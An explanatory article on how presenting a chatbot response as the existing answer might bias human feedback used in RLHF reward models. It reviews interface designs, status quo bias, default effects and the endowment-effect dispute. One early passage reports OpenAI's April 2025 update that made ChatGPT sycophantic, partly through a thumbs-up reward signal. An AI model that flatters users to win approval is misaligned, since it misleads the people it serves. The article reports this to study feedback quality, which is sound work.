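# How presenting a response as the existing one changes human feedback used to train AI models

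## How a human comparison becomes training data, and where an existing answer enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which response is better. Chatbot developers use it after a model has learned to produce fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. The judges may be paid annotators or ordinary users. In the simplest case, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks one.

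The person may see two new responses, or an answer already on the screen and a possible replacement. In other cases, there is a single answer, which the person may accept or rewrite. Psychologists and economists have found that people often favour an option because it is the current one, a tendency called status quo bias (see the next section for its size). If people do the same with AI responses, then part of what developers treat as human preference comes from how the answers were presented. No known study has tested this directly by randomly labelling a chatbot response as the existing one and measuring how choices change. The available evidence comes from related experiments, and applying it requires knowing where in the training process such an effect could enter.

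### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a language model writes two responses to the request "Explain to a ten-year-old why ice floats." Response A is short and compares ice to a loosely packed suitcase, while response B is longer and mentions hydrogen bonds. An annotator reads both and picks A, and the developer stores the request, both responses and the choice. The recorded judgment that A is better than B is called a preference label.

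Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a single score. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT, with several reward signals instead of one. An April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and judged that the new signal had probably contributed. Quirks in how people give feedback can therefore affect how the finished chatbot behaves.

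The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

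In training, the developer starts from the annotators' choices and adjusts the scores until the formula's predictions fit them. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so the less likely choice changes the scores more. If 73 annotators in 100 pick A, a gap of about 1 between the scores fits best. If only 60 do, the best gap is about 0.41.

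Nothing in this formula refers to the screen. The score r(A) depends on the request and on the text of A. If some feature of the display moves A's share from 60 to 73 in 100, the whole change ends up in the scores of the texts. (A later section adds a term to the formula that can absorb it.)

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the pipeline assumes each person has a preference about the responses, the annotation task captures it, and pooling many people's answers recovers the true signal. They accept that this is reasonable where one response is clearly better, but argue that for ambiguous or value-laden questions people often construct a preference on the spot, and that wording and order of presentation can then affect it. An "existing answer" label would be another such influence. How much it matters in practice is hard to say. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of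 a book on RLHF, Lambert describes interface design as more art than science and says the effect of subtle interface changes is not well studied. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative on the screen, so the way that alternative is shown is part of the measurement.

### Three ways to show the same two texts

In a **fresh pair**, the person sees A and B side by side, with neither marked as existing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of this type, with 40,476 samples, released for the chip company Nvidia. Two different language models each wrote a response to the same request, and three to five annotators compared the responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no tie, but annotators could declare that neither response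 was valid. The labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" don't mark either response as the existing one. Consumer products use this format too. Google's *Feedback*, a policy page for its AI Studio website, describes an occasional side-by-side comparison in which users choose the response they prefer.

**Incumbent against challenger.** Now suppose A is already on the screen, and the person asks the chatbot to try again. The chatbot produces B and asks whether it is an improvement. A is the incumbent, the response presented as existing, and B is the challenger. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023 ChatGPT asked users who had regenerated a response whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Of the 526 ChatGPT users surveyed, 62.9% had given this kind of feedback. The sample was young and keen on technology, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn against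 generalising from it, but the prompt was clearly not obscure.

OpenAI has since changed the interface. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two responses. In a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user quotes the notice above such a pair: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The quoted words show that a new version exists but do not identify which response came from it. In another forum thread, *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a reply to ZhurinovBeket explains that the newer "Try again" button replaces the earlier answer instead of keeping both in view. A user who compares the two then has to judge the earlier answer from memory.

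It is less clear how far these comparisons feed into training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a piece of feedback, even when the user has otherwise opted out of training. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, and side-by-side preferences as one of the measures it checks when testing a new model on a small group of users. The account does not mention the better-or-worse answers.

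**One answer to accept or edit.** The person sees only A and may approve it or change it. *Sending Feedback*, a documentation page from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lists the fields for this kind of feedback. One field records whether the response was good. Another, "desired_response", holds the new text if an annotator edits the response. If the annotator accepts it unchanged, there is no second text, so there is no pair for fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

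Editing a response does create a pair, the original and the edited version, and developers have used such pairs as comparison data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes a procedure in which annotators chose between two new responses and then improved the chosen one, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some of the resulting data ranks three texts, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The procedure itself puts the edited response first. In conversations where the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators edited a message only if both candidates had major problems.

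Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a companion to the Nvidia dataset above, had one group of people comment on a response and a separate group edit it using those comments. The main editing set contains 14,461 original responses. It leaves out responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. A smaller set pairs good edits with unsatisfactory ones, and counts an unchanged copy of the original as unsatisfactory. The original therefore loses to its edited version by rule, even if a reader who saw both texts without labels would have preferred the original.

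### Defining the incumbency effect

To find out whether the label "existing" changes a choice, one has to hold the two texts fixed and swap the label. The incumbency effect is

P(A chosen | A incumbent) − P(A chosen | B incumbent)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Here is an example with invented numbers. Two hundred annotators see the two explanations of floating ice, and a coin toss decides which response each of them sees marked as the current answer. When A is the incumbent, 68 in 100 choose A. When B is the incumbent, 52 in 100 choose A. The incumbency effect is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

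A wins in both groups, presumably because it is the better explanation for a child, and subtracting one group's win rate from the other's removes that advantage. The 68% alone would not show that the label had an effect, because a good response can win 68% of its comparisons without a label. The effect can also be negative, if people tend to prefer whatever is new.

The 16-point gap is the difference between two labelled displays, so it doesn't measure what people would choose without labels. To measure that, an experiment needs a third group that sees both responses unlabelled. Suppose (the numbers are still invented) that 60 in 100 of this group choose A. Then each labelled display shifts the choices by 8 points, in opposite directions. If 67 in 100 choose A instead, marking A as the incumbent hardly changes the choices, and nearly the whole effect comes from the display in which A is the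 challenger.

With only two answers, though, every vote the incumbent gains is one the challenger loses. To show whether a label helps the incumbent or only hurts the challenger, the experiment also needs to let people choose neither, as the "same" option did in ChatGPT's 2023 prompt. The table shows two outcomes next to a baseline, all invented.

| Display (invented figures) | A is better | Same | B is better |
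|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pair | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| A incumbent, first outcome | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| A incumbent, second outcome | 58% | 7% | 35% |

In the first outcome, 13 in 100 people move from "B is better" to "same". People are harder to convince that the challenger is an improvement, but they don't like the incumbent more than before. In the second outcome, the challenger keeps its supporters, but people who would have seen no difference now choose the incumbent. Readers need the fresh-pair row to tell which share changed.

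Developers may lose this distinction when they prepare the data. Meta's team trained on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer ones, and the Nvidia team excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward-model training. If a developer drops the "same" votes in the table, A's share of the remaining votes is 56% for the fresh pair, 67% for the first outcome and 62% for the second, so both labelled displays appear to show a stronger preference for A than the fresh pair does.

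The definition does not directly fit the accept-or-edit screen, because the person sees only one text. To apply it there, an experimenter would have to give A to one group and B to another, then compare the texts the two groups end up with.

### Position, source and quality

In real products, the existing answer usually differs from the new one in more than its label, and position is the easiest difference to overlook. When a user regenerates an answer, the original comes first, so a habit of favouring the first text would look like a preference for the existing answer. Pairs in which neither response is presented as the existing one allow a rough check on position alone. In HelpSteer3-Preference, where negative scores favour Response 1 and positive scores favour Response 2, Wang and colleagues found a mean of −0.003 with a standard deviation of 1.95, which they took as a sign of low position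 bias. Coding tasks leaned slightly towards Response 1, at −0.128, though they note that this could also come from an uneven placement of stronger and weaker models. These results don't measure preference for an existing answer, but they suggest that trained annotators have no large average bias towards either position. An experiment can remove any remaining position effect by putting the existing answer second half the time.

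Beliefs about who wrote a response may also affect which one people choose, separately from which one is presented as the existing response. A user who reads that a new version of ChatGPT is on trial may expect the newer model to be better and pick the response that looks like its work, which could work against the incumbent. Google records which model wrote each response, but that record cannot influence voters who don't see it. An annotator who has just edited a response to improve it also knows that part of the result is their own writing. To isolate the effect of incumbency, both texts should come with the same information about their origin, or with none.

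The product data are weakest on real differences in quality. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes regenerating answers because of server errors and then being asked "Was this response better or worse?" about an original that had never appeared. *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* contains the same complaint, and in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion* a software developer adds that "better" could refer to speed as easily as to content. When the original was missing, a vote for the new answer only meant that the user preferred it to an error message. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often this happened.

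Editing also changes the content of responses. In HelpSteer3, the average response grew from about 1,643 to 1,813 characters. Coding responses grew by 782 characters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases. Someone who prefers the edited code may therefore just prefer code with comments.

Even when both answers load properly, the user decides when a comparison takes place by asking for another answer. People who were content with the first answer had little reason to ask, so those who were asked whether the new answer was better or worse were mostly people who already wanted something different. Regenerated answers could win most of those comparisons even if labeling the first answer as the existing one biased people toward it.

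## What experiments show when an option is labelled the status quo

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the first controlled experiments on status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, more than three-quarters of them first-year business students. The students had 20 to 25 minutes to answer in class and were not paid.

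### One budget question in three versions

In one question, a highway safety commission has to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer roads. In the neutral version, the student picks a split. In another, the commission currently spends 60% on cars and 40% on roads, and the student chooses between keeping that budget and moving to 50–50. In a third, the current split is 50–50 and the proposed change is to 60–40. Each student saw only one version.

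| What students read | Chose 60–40 | Chose 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 is the current budget | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| Neither is current | 11 of 24 (46%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 50–50 is the current budget | 4 of 17 (24%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |

When the 60–40 plan was the status quo, 61% of students chose it, compared with 24% when another option was the status quo, an effect of about 37 percentage points. However, the groups were so small that one student choosing differently would have changed a group's percentage by four to six points.

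Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested twelve such pairs, and the effect varied widely. It was largest for a choice between two college jobs, where 80% picked the East Coast job if they already held it and 21% did if they held the West Coast one. For a choice between a tan car and a white one, the effect was reversed, and people were 12 points less likely to pick a car when it was the status quo. The average effect over the twelve pairs was about 20 points. Across all the questions, including those with three or four options, people chose 46 of the 66 options most often as the status quo, less often in the neutral version and least often as an alternative, as expected.

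Two details of the design make these numbers hard to apply to AI responses. The current option always came first in the status quo versions, while the order varied in the neutral version, so a habit of picking the first item could account for part of the effect. The options were also worded differently. Students in the neutral group read two percentages, while those in the status quo groups read about keeping or changing present amounts. The wording of two chatbot responses would be the same whichever one carried the label.

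The students mostly hadn't noticed the framing. In discussions afterwards they accepted that the group had shown a bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Asking annotators whether an "existing answer" label influenced them would therefore be a poor way to detect its effect.

### Where the 59 to 41 estimate comes from

To summarise the results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two straight lines to the choice shares:

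share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

If an option gets 50% in the neutral version, the first line gives 58.5% when it is the status quo, and the second gives 41.5% when it is the alternative (59% and 41% with unrounded coefficients). The paper uses an election as an example. Two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office would split it 59 to 41 if one were the incumbent, and a candidate with only 39% support in the neutral case could still narrowly win as the incumbent.

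This estimate is extrapolated from students' answers to questions about budgets, jobs, investments and car colours, not from votes, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser call the election a metaphor. Applying it to chatbot responses would extrapolate even further. If the estimate did apply, a response that 39 in 100 annotators preferred when neither response was labelled as the existing one would be chosen as often as its rival once it was presented as the existing answer.

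### Close pairs, clear pairs and longer lists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that status quo bias was weaker where preferences were stronger, although this depends on what one compares. If the same pattern held in feedback used to train AI models, labelling a response as the existing one would do little harm when one response is plainly better.

An option that 90% of people choose in the neutral version gets about 92% when it is labelled the status quo. It gains only 2 points because few people are left to switch to it. When it is the alternative to the status quo, it drops to about 75%, a loss of 15 points. The gap between the two labelled versions is 17 points, the same as for an option that starts at 50%. This equal gap follows from the model, so it is not a discovery. The shares of two competing options must add up to 100%, which means the two lines must have the same slope and stay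 the same distance apart.

In the raw figures, the incumbency effect averages 19 points in the six pairs with the closest neutral votes and 21 points in the six most lopsided ones. Without the East Coast job question, the second average falls to 13. The label may matter less when one option is clearly preferred, but twelve pairs with about 20 to 60 students in each group are too few to show it.

The safest conclusion for response pairs is that the status quo label can decide which response gets the majority when the two are close in quality. If one response is clearly better, it will usually win whichever response is labelled, but its margin may be much smaller when the label is on the other response than when neither is labelled.

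The number of options matters in a similar way. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found no significant difference between the lines for two, three and four options, so the same formula covers them all, but it raises small shares by a larger proportion. With four equally popular options, the incumbent's share rises from 25% to 38.5%, an increase of more than half. With two, it rises from 50% to 59%, an increase of less than a fifth. By this reasoning, an interface that shows the existing answer beside three new drafts would favour the existing answer more strongly than one that shows it beside a single new draft.

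In all these questions the experimenters decided what the status quo was, but someone who picks one of two responses and continues the conversation from it creates their own status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested self-created status quos with students who leased aircraft for an imaginary airline over two years and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the cleanest version, 87% leased a large fleet in the first year if the economic forecast was good. When a bad first year came before the good one, only 66% did so in the good year, which suggests that some students kept the smaller fleets they had already chosen. Only two of the four versions clearly supported this effect, and in one the differences ran slightly in the opposite direction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attributed this to an extra option with more advertising, which students liked whether the forecast was good or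 bad.

### The 2021 replication

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American adults recruited online. They registered their plans in advance and surveyed two samples, of 311 and 316 people, a year apart. The first sample answered the budget and car-colour questions, and the second answered all four. Every question listed its four options in random order, so position could no longer explain a preference for the current option. Participants had to identify the current state correctly before choosing.

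The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds that people choose an option when it is labelled the status quo with the odds that they choose it when it is labelled an alternative. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same. If 25% of people choose an option when it is labelled an alternative, a ratio of 2.47 means that about 45% choose it when it is labelled the status quo.

| Question | Odds ratios for the four options | Did the bias reappear? |
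|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 2.47 or higher in the first sample, 2.78 or higher in the second | Yes |
| College jobs | 1.81 to 4.88 | Yes |
| Investments | 1.66 to 3.15 | Yes, but not reliably for every option |
| Car colour | First sample: no significant effect. Second sample: 3.11 for red, 2.33 for tan, no reliable effect for silver or white | No |

The three successful replications matter more than the original results because the 1988 groups were often too small to measure an effect of this size reliably. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the original comparisons had, on average, a 57% chance of detecting the reported effects.

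The replication found no pull towards the status quo in the car question, where a dealer calls to say that a car in a certain colour is available, and the buyer may keep that colour or ask for another. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing the colour cost nothing, and the buyer knew exactly what the change would bring. The dealer had made the first choice, only two days earlier. Most people also know which colours they like, whereas few have firm views on highway budgets. The replication did not test these explanations separately.

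Labelling a chatbot's first answer as the existing one would be expected to have little or no effect on which answer a user prefers. The user loses nothing by replacing it, can read the alternative, and didn't write the original, which has existed for perhaps a minute. The effect may be larger for some requests, because it also depends on how settled the user's preference is. People may be as sure that a sum is wrong as they are that they dislike a colour, but they may have no settled preference between two decent explanations of why ice floats.

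How much a person knows about each option may also matter. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) found the bias only when one option was ambiguous and the other was not, whichever of the two was the status quo. Two responses shown in full on one screen resemble the conditions without bias, where both options were ambiguous or neither was. A user who has regenerated an answer and must judge the old one from memory knows one text better than the other, which is closer to the condition that produced the bias. The comparison is loose, since forgetting part of a text differs from facing an ambiguous option.

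### When only the label changes

Outside the laboratory, people usually have reasons to keep a current option besides its being the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied the health plans of Harvard employees. In the oldest group they compared, aged 52 to 61, half of the long-standing members were in the established Blue Cross plan, compared with 25% of new members. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. Comparing health plans is tedious, though, and leaving one can mean leaving a doctor. An annotator choosing between two responses doesn't face these obstacles, so experiments that remove them are more relevant.

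Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), in *Loss aversion and status quo label bias*, found that people considered a public policy more attractive when the experimenters called it the status quo. Nobody owned the policy, and the design ruled out other explanations such as the effort of changing it. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel attribute the result to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. On this account, the label makes people see the policy's advantages as things they could lose and the rival's advantages as gains.

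The same reasoning would apply to the two explanations of floating ice. If the short one is labelled as the existing response, switching to the longer one means losing simplicity, and the added chemistry is only a bonus. With the labels reversed, losing the chemistry would weigh more. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel could predict the size of the label's effect from such a model. Their result shows that a label alone can shift people's preferences between policies, but it doesn't show the same for texts they have just read.

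The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall proposed a simpler explanation in papers from 2009 and 2010: people tend to assume that whatever exists is good, and that whatever has existed for a long time is better. The researchers mention "products to politicians, companies to cultures" in *Longer is Better?*, a University of Arkansas news release about the second paper. If they are right, a label such as "current answer" could help a response even if nobody thinks about gains or losses. Age should hardly help a response that appeared a moment ago, but it could help a standard reply that customer-service staff have used for years and now compare with a chatbot's version.

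Other experiments find a preference for the newer option. Jie and Li (2015), in *Consumer Mere Newness Bias*, told 156 people that two comic strips both had high ratings, and asked whether they would rather read the one released that morning or the one from a week earlier. About 73% chose the new one. In another experiment, 107 people bet on one of two rolls of a fair die, and 75% picked that morning's roll over one from a week before, although both were equally likely to win.

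The preference for the newer option was easy to overturn. When people heard that an older joke was "slightly funnier" than a newer one, 69% chose the older joke. Jie and Li also asked people to choose between two identical bottles of wine that had left the cellar on different days. Among those who had to pick one, 68% took the bottle that had left more recently. Among those who could also say they had no preference, 56% did so, 40% took the more recent bottle and 4% took the other. Much of the apparent preference for newer options may therefore come from people breaking ties when they are forced to choose. An annotation form without a "same" button also forces annotators to break ties.

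People in the comic, joke and die experiments chose before they saw what they would get, whereas annotators read the responses first. One of Jie and Li's experiments is closer to annotation. About 300 people read a film summary that differed only in its last sentence, which described the film as either newly released or several years old. On average, people would pay $6.43 to see the film if it was described as new and $4.21 if it was described as old. Stated interest in seeing it barely differed between the two groups, so the price difference may partly reflect what people are used to paying for old films, although the result held after Jie and Li accounted for cinema habits.

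Calling something "improved" may be more persuasive than calling it "new". *The Revision Bias* (2019) reports eleven studies in which people thought things were better because someone had revised them, even without any objective improvement. Some of the participants were business students revising their CVs. A chatbot that offers a second answer and asks whether it is better presents that answer as a revision. The second answer then has the advantage of being a revision, but no result from 1988 or later shows whether this outweighs the first answer's advantage of already existing.

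### Defaults, where keeping an option takes less effort

A default is the option that takes effect if a person changes nothing. It is often also the status quo, but unlike an option that is only labelled that way, it takes less effort to accept than to reject.

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated two well-known experiments with 1,920 American participants. In the first, people imagined moving to a new state and choosing whether to register as an organ donor. One answer was already selected, and they could keep it by clicking "Next" or select the other answer first. In the original 2003 experiment, 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. The replication also found a default effect.

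In the second experiment, participants said whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. This time the preselected answer made no detectable difference, although people agreed more often when the question was worded positively. Changing the answer took one extra click in both experiments, so saving a click is unlikely to fully explain the effect in the organ donation experiment. Participants in that experiment also read that the state did or did not enroll people automatically, and they may have taken this as a recommendation.

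In *Partitioning default effects*, Dinner and colleagues (2011) tried to separate three explanations for why defaults influence choice: they save effort, they imply a recommendation, and they serve as a point of comparison. People chose between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones. The default changed which questions people asked themselves about the two bulbs, and changing those questions could weaken the default's effect. This suggests a remedy to test in annotation, such as asking annotators to consider the new response's strengths before they judge the existing one.

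Gilad Feldman, who worked on both replications above, has planned a larger version of the light-bulb study with Mei Yam. It would vary separately which bulbs are already installed and which option is the default, with a neutral version of each. This design could show how much of a default's effect comes from the status quo alone. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, accepted the plan before any data existed. No published results are known.

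Pooled estimates of default effects combine saved clicks, implied advice and attachment to the current state, so even a perfectly accurate average could not separate them. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and others found that default effects varied widely and were stronger in consumer choices than in environmental ones. Laurens van Gestel, who reviewed the light-bulb plan, counts that analysis among several that found medium to strong effects. Critics have argued that selective publication inflates estimates for "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. Van Gestel points out that this criticism covers nudges in general, and that the 2019 analysis found that large default effects were, if anything, underreported.

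### Which experiments come closest to annotation

An annotator who compares two responses owns neither, reads both in full and can pick either with one click. The two-option questions from 1988 have a suitable form for comparison with this task, since they involve a single choice and include a neutral version. But the students had to imagine the consequences of a budget or a job, whereas annotators can read the complete responses and check them for mistakes. A status quo label should therefore influence annotators less, at least when the difference between the responses is easy to see.

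Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel's policy experiments best isolate the effect of the label, while Jie and Li's film summaries are the closest material to AI responses, since people read identical text under different labels. The two studies lead to opposite expectations for a regenerated answer, because one label favours the existing option and the other favours the new one. The exact wording may therefore matter a good deal. For example, "current answer" and "previous attempt" could describe the same text, but only the first makes it sound worth keeping.

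When a screen shows one answer to accept or edit, accepting takes a click and editing takes work. The organ donation experiment is therefore a better guide to this case than any comparison between two labelled options. The match is still rough, because changing a donor status took one extra click, while rewriting a response can take several minutes.

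## Why people keep what they are given: the endowment-effect dispute

In the status quo questionnaires, people mostly imagined what they had. Economists have also given people real objects and offered to swap them for others, and they have argued for decades about why so few people accept. Some of the proposed causes could affect an annotator comparing two AI responses, while others depend on owning something.

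*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) describes the best-known experiment. In one class at the University of Victoria, 76 students received a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire and then heard that they could swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Those who wanted to swap held up a coloured paper marked "trade". Another class of 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 chose between the two without being given either first.

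Of the students who started with a mug, 89% kept it. Of those who started with chocolate, 90% kept it and 10% traded it for a mug. When students had a free choice, 56% took the mug. Compared with that, starting with a mug raised the share who ended up with one by 33 percentage points, and starting with chocolate lowered it by 46. If the object in hand counts as the incumbent, the incumbency effect is 89 − 10 = 79 points, about four times the average in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's two-option questions.

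Economists call this pattern an exchange asymmetry. Its more common name, the endowment effect, suggests that ownership causes it, which is the point in dispute.

### The loss-aversion account

Endowment effect theory explains the asymmetry by loss aversion. Suppose a mug is worth m to someone who gains it, and a chocolate bar is worth c. Giving either one up hurts λ times as much as gaining it pleases, where λ (lambda) is greater than 1. Then:

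a mug owner swaps only if c > λm

a chocolate owner swaps only if m > λc

Suppose a student values the mug at 5 and the chocolate at 4, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2). Given a free choice, the student picks the mug. If the student already has the chocolate, swapping would gain 5 and lose 2 × 4 = 8, so the student keeps the chocolate. The same student would also keep the mug if given that instead. On this account, Knetsch's 79-point gap is the share of students for whom neither object was worth more than λ times the other.

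The theory also predicts that owners will ask more for an object than other people will pay. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) tested this in a series of small markets. In the first, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, which differed from student to student. The expected number of trades was 11 in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Then every other student received a mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Because the mugs were assigned by seat, about half of them should have passed to students who valued them more, again in 11 trades. In four rounds the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

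The tokens served as a control. If the students had found trading a bother or misread the forms, they should have traded too few tokens as well. Loss aversion should not affect tokens, because people value them only for the cash. Kahneman and colleagues say it should not affect goods held for resale either.

In a later experiment, researchers split 77 students into three groups. Sellers had a mug and said whether they would sell it at each price in a list. Buyers said whether they would pay each of those prices for a mug. Choosers had no mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money. Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, since each would leave with either a mug or cash.

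| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers valued the mug 2.0 to 2.3 times as highly as choosers did, which gives a rough estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that there were few trades mainly because owners were reluctant to sell, although buyers in the second group also offered clearly less than choosers.

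An annotator who picks one of two responses is a chooser and gives nothing up. Kahneman and colleagues report in a footnote that physically handing over the object gave a more consistent effect in informal pilot experiments than promising it for later. A label on a screen is weaker than either. If ownership causes the asymmetry, Knetsch's 79-point difference is a poor guide to the size of any effect on annotators.

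### Did people misunderstand the pricing task?

The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that the price gap revealed anything about preferences. People are used to bargaining, where it helps to ask for more than an object is worth to you and to offer less. Experimenters try to prevent this by drawing the price at random. Sellers state the lowest price they would accept. If the drawn price is at least that high, they sell at the drawn price; otherwise, they keep the object. A false answer can only hurt them. If an owner values a mug at $4 but asks for $6, and the drawn price is $5, the owner keeps the mug instead of receiving $5.

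In another experiment, Knetsch first asked students for the lowest whole-dollar price at which they would sell a ticket that the experimenter would redeem for $2.50. The right answer was $3. Knetsch stopped the experiment in four groups because more than a quarter of the students got it wrong, and 14 of the 80 students in the other five groups also did. Students who started with chocolate bars valued them at about $1.83 each, compared with $0.90 among students who started with money. The mistakes don't explain this gap, because most of the students who made them asked for too little, which would make the gap smaller.

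In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. When the participants priced mugs, owners did not ask significantly more than buyers offered. Plott and Zeiler concluded that the gap usually found between the two prices reflects misunderstanding of the task.

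The token markets seem to count against this, because students who misunderstood the procedure should have mispriced tokens too. But each token's value was printed on the form, so a student could copy the number. A mug owner had to come up with a value, which bargaining habits could influence more easily. Both results can be right if confusion matters mainly when people are unsure what something is worth to them.

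### The 2007 experiments on swapping

The students in Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate never named a price, so misunderstood prices cannot explain the exchange asymmetry. Plott and Zeiler instead looked for an explanation in how experimenters hand out the objects and collect the decisions.

Knetsch's procedure leaves room for at least three other causes:

- **The gift as a signal.** When an experimenter picks a mug as the reward for a whole class, students may infer that the mug is the better or more expensive item.
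- **Politeness.** Students may feel that it is rude to hand back a gift.
- **Visible choices.** A student who holds up a "trade" sign does so in front of the class, and someone who is undecided may wait to see what others do.

None of these requires loss aversion. They fit classical preference theory, in which owning an object doesn't change its value to a person, but information and social consequences can still affect whether the person keeps it.

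Plott and Zeiler (2007), in *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory*, changed the procedures to remove such influences, and the asymmetry disappeared. It returned when they used the traditional type of procedure. Endowment effect theory predicted an asymmetry under both sets of procedures, because participants owned their objects in each. Plott and Zeiler took the results as a rejection of the theory.

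Making the endowment effect disappear and reappear by changing the procedure is strong evidence that procedure matters, but weaker evidence about which part of it matters. If an experimenter removes the signal, the awkwardness and the audience together, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. A developer would want to know this because an "existing answer" label can easily act as a signal of quality, while annotators who work alone at a screen have no audience.

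Loss aversion depends on a reference state, the situation that people see as their own and compare others with. Drawing on new experiments, Knetsch and Wong (2009) object in *The endowment effect and the reference state* that the new procedures removed distractions but also weakened people's sense of this state, which is probably why the asymmetry vanishes. They add that such conditions are a poor match for most situations in which people value things.

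This objection is hard to settle with mug experiments. If an experimenter says less about a gift, the gift is a weaker signal, but the participant may also feel less like its owner. The disagreement matters less for annotation, because two texts on a screen, which annotators are not given and will not take home, resemble the conditions in which the asymmetry disappeared. Any asymmetry due to ownership should therefore be small, whether those conditions remove a false signal or a real sense of ownership.

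### Lotteries, replications and experienced traders

In a comment on the 2005 paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that its participants had also priced lotteries. The paper left out those data, which showed a clear and persistent gap between sellers' and buyers' prices. When the three researchers repeated the procedure, they again found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. So the training did not remove price gaps in general.

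Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lottery rounds were training, so participants were still learning the procedure and their answers couldn't test the theory. They conceded that their abstract, which mentioned lotteries and mugs together, should have called the lotteries training tools. They also found signs of confusion in the new data. Four of the "lotteries" paid a fixed sum of 20 to 40 pence. For each one, between 19% and 28% of the new participants gave a value that made no sense, compared with 3% to 5% in the original experiment.

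In the lottery data of Isoni and colleagues, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the top prize, and 1.8% were at or below the bottom prize. For buying prices, the figures were 3.8% and 14.0%. Plott and Zeiler conjecture that the question changed people's beliefs, so that sellers expected to win the top prize and buyers expected the bottom one. This conjecture rests on a minority of extreme answers. If it is right, a label could similarly change an annotator's beliefs about a response, such as how likely it is to contain an error, without changing the annotator's taste in responses.

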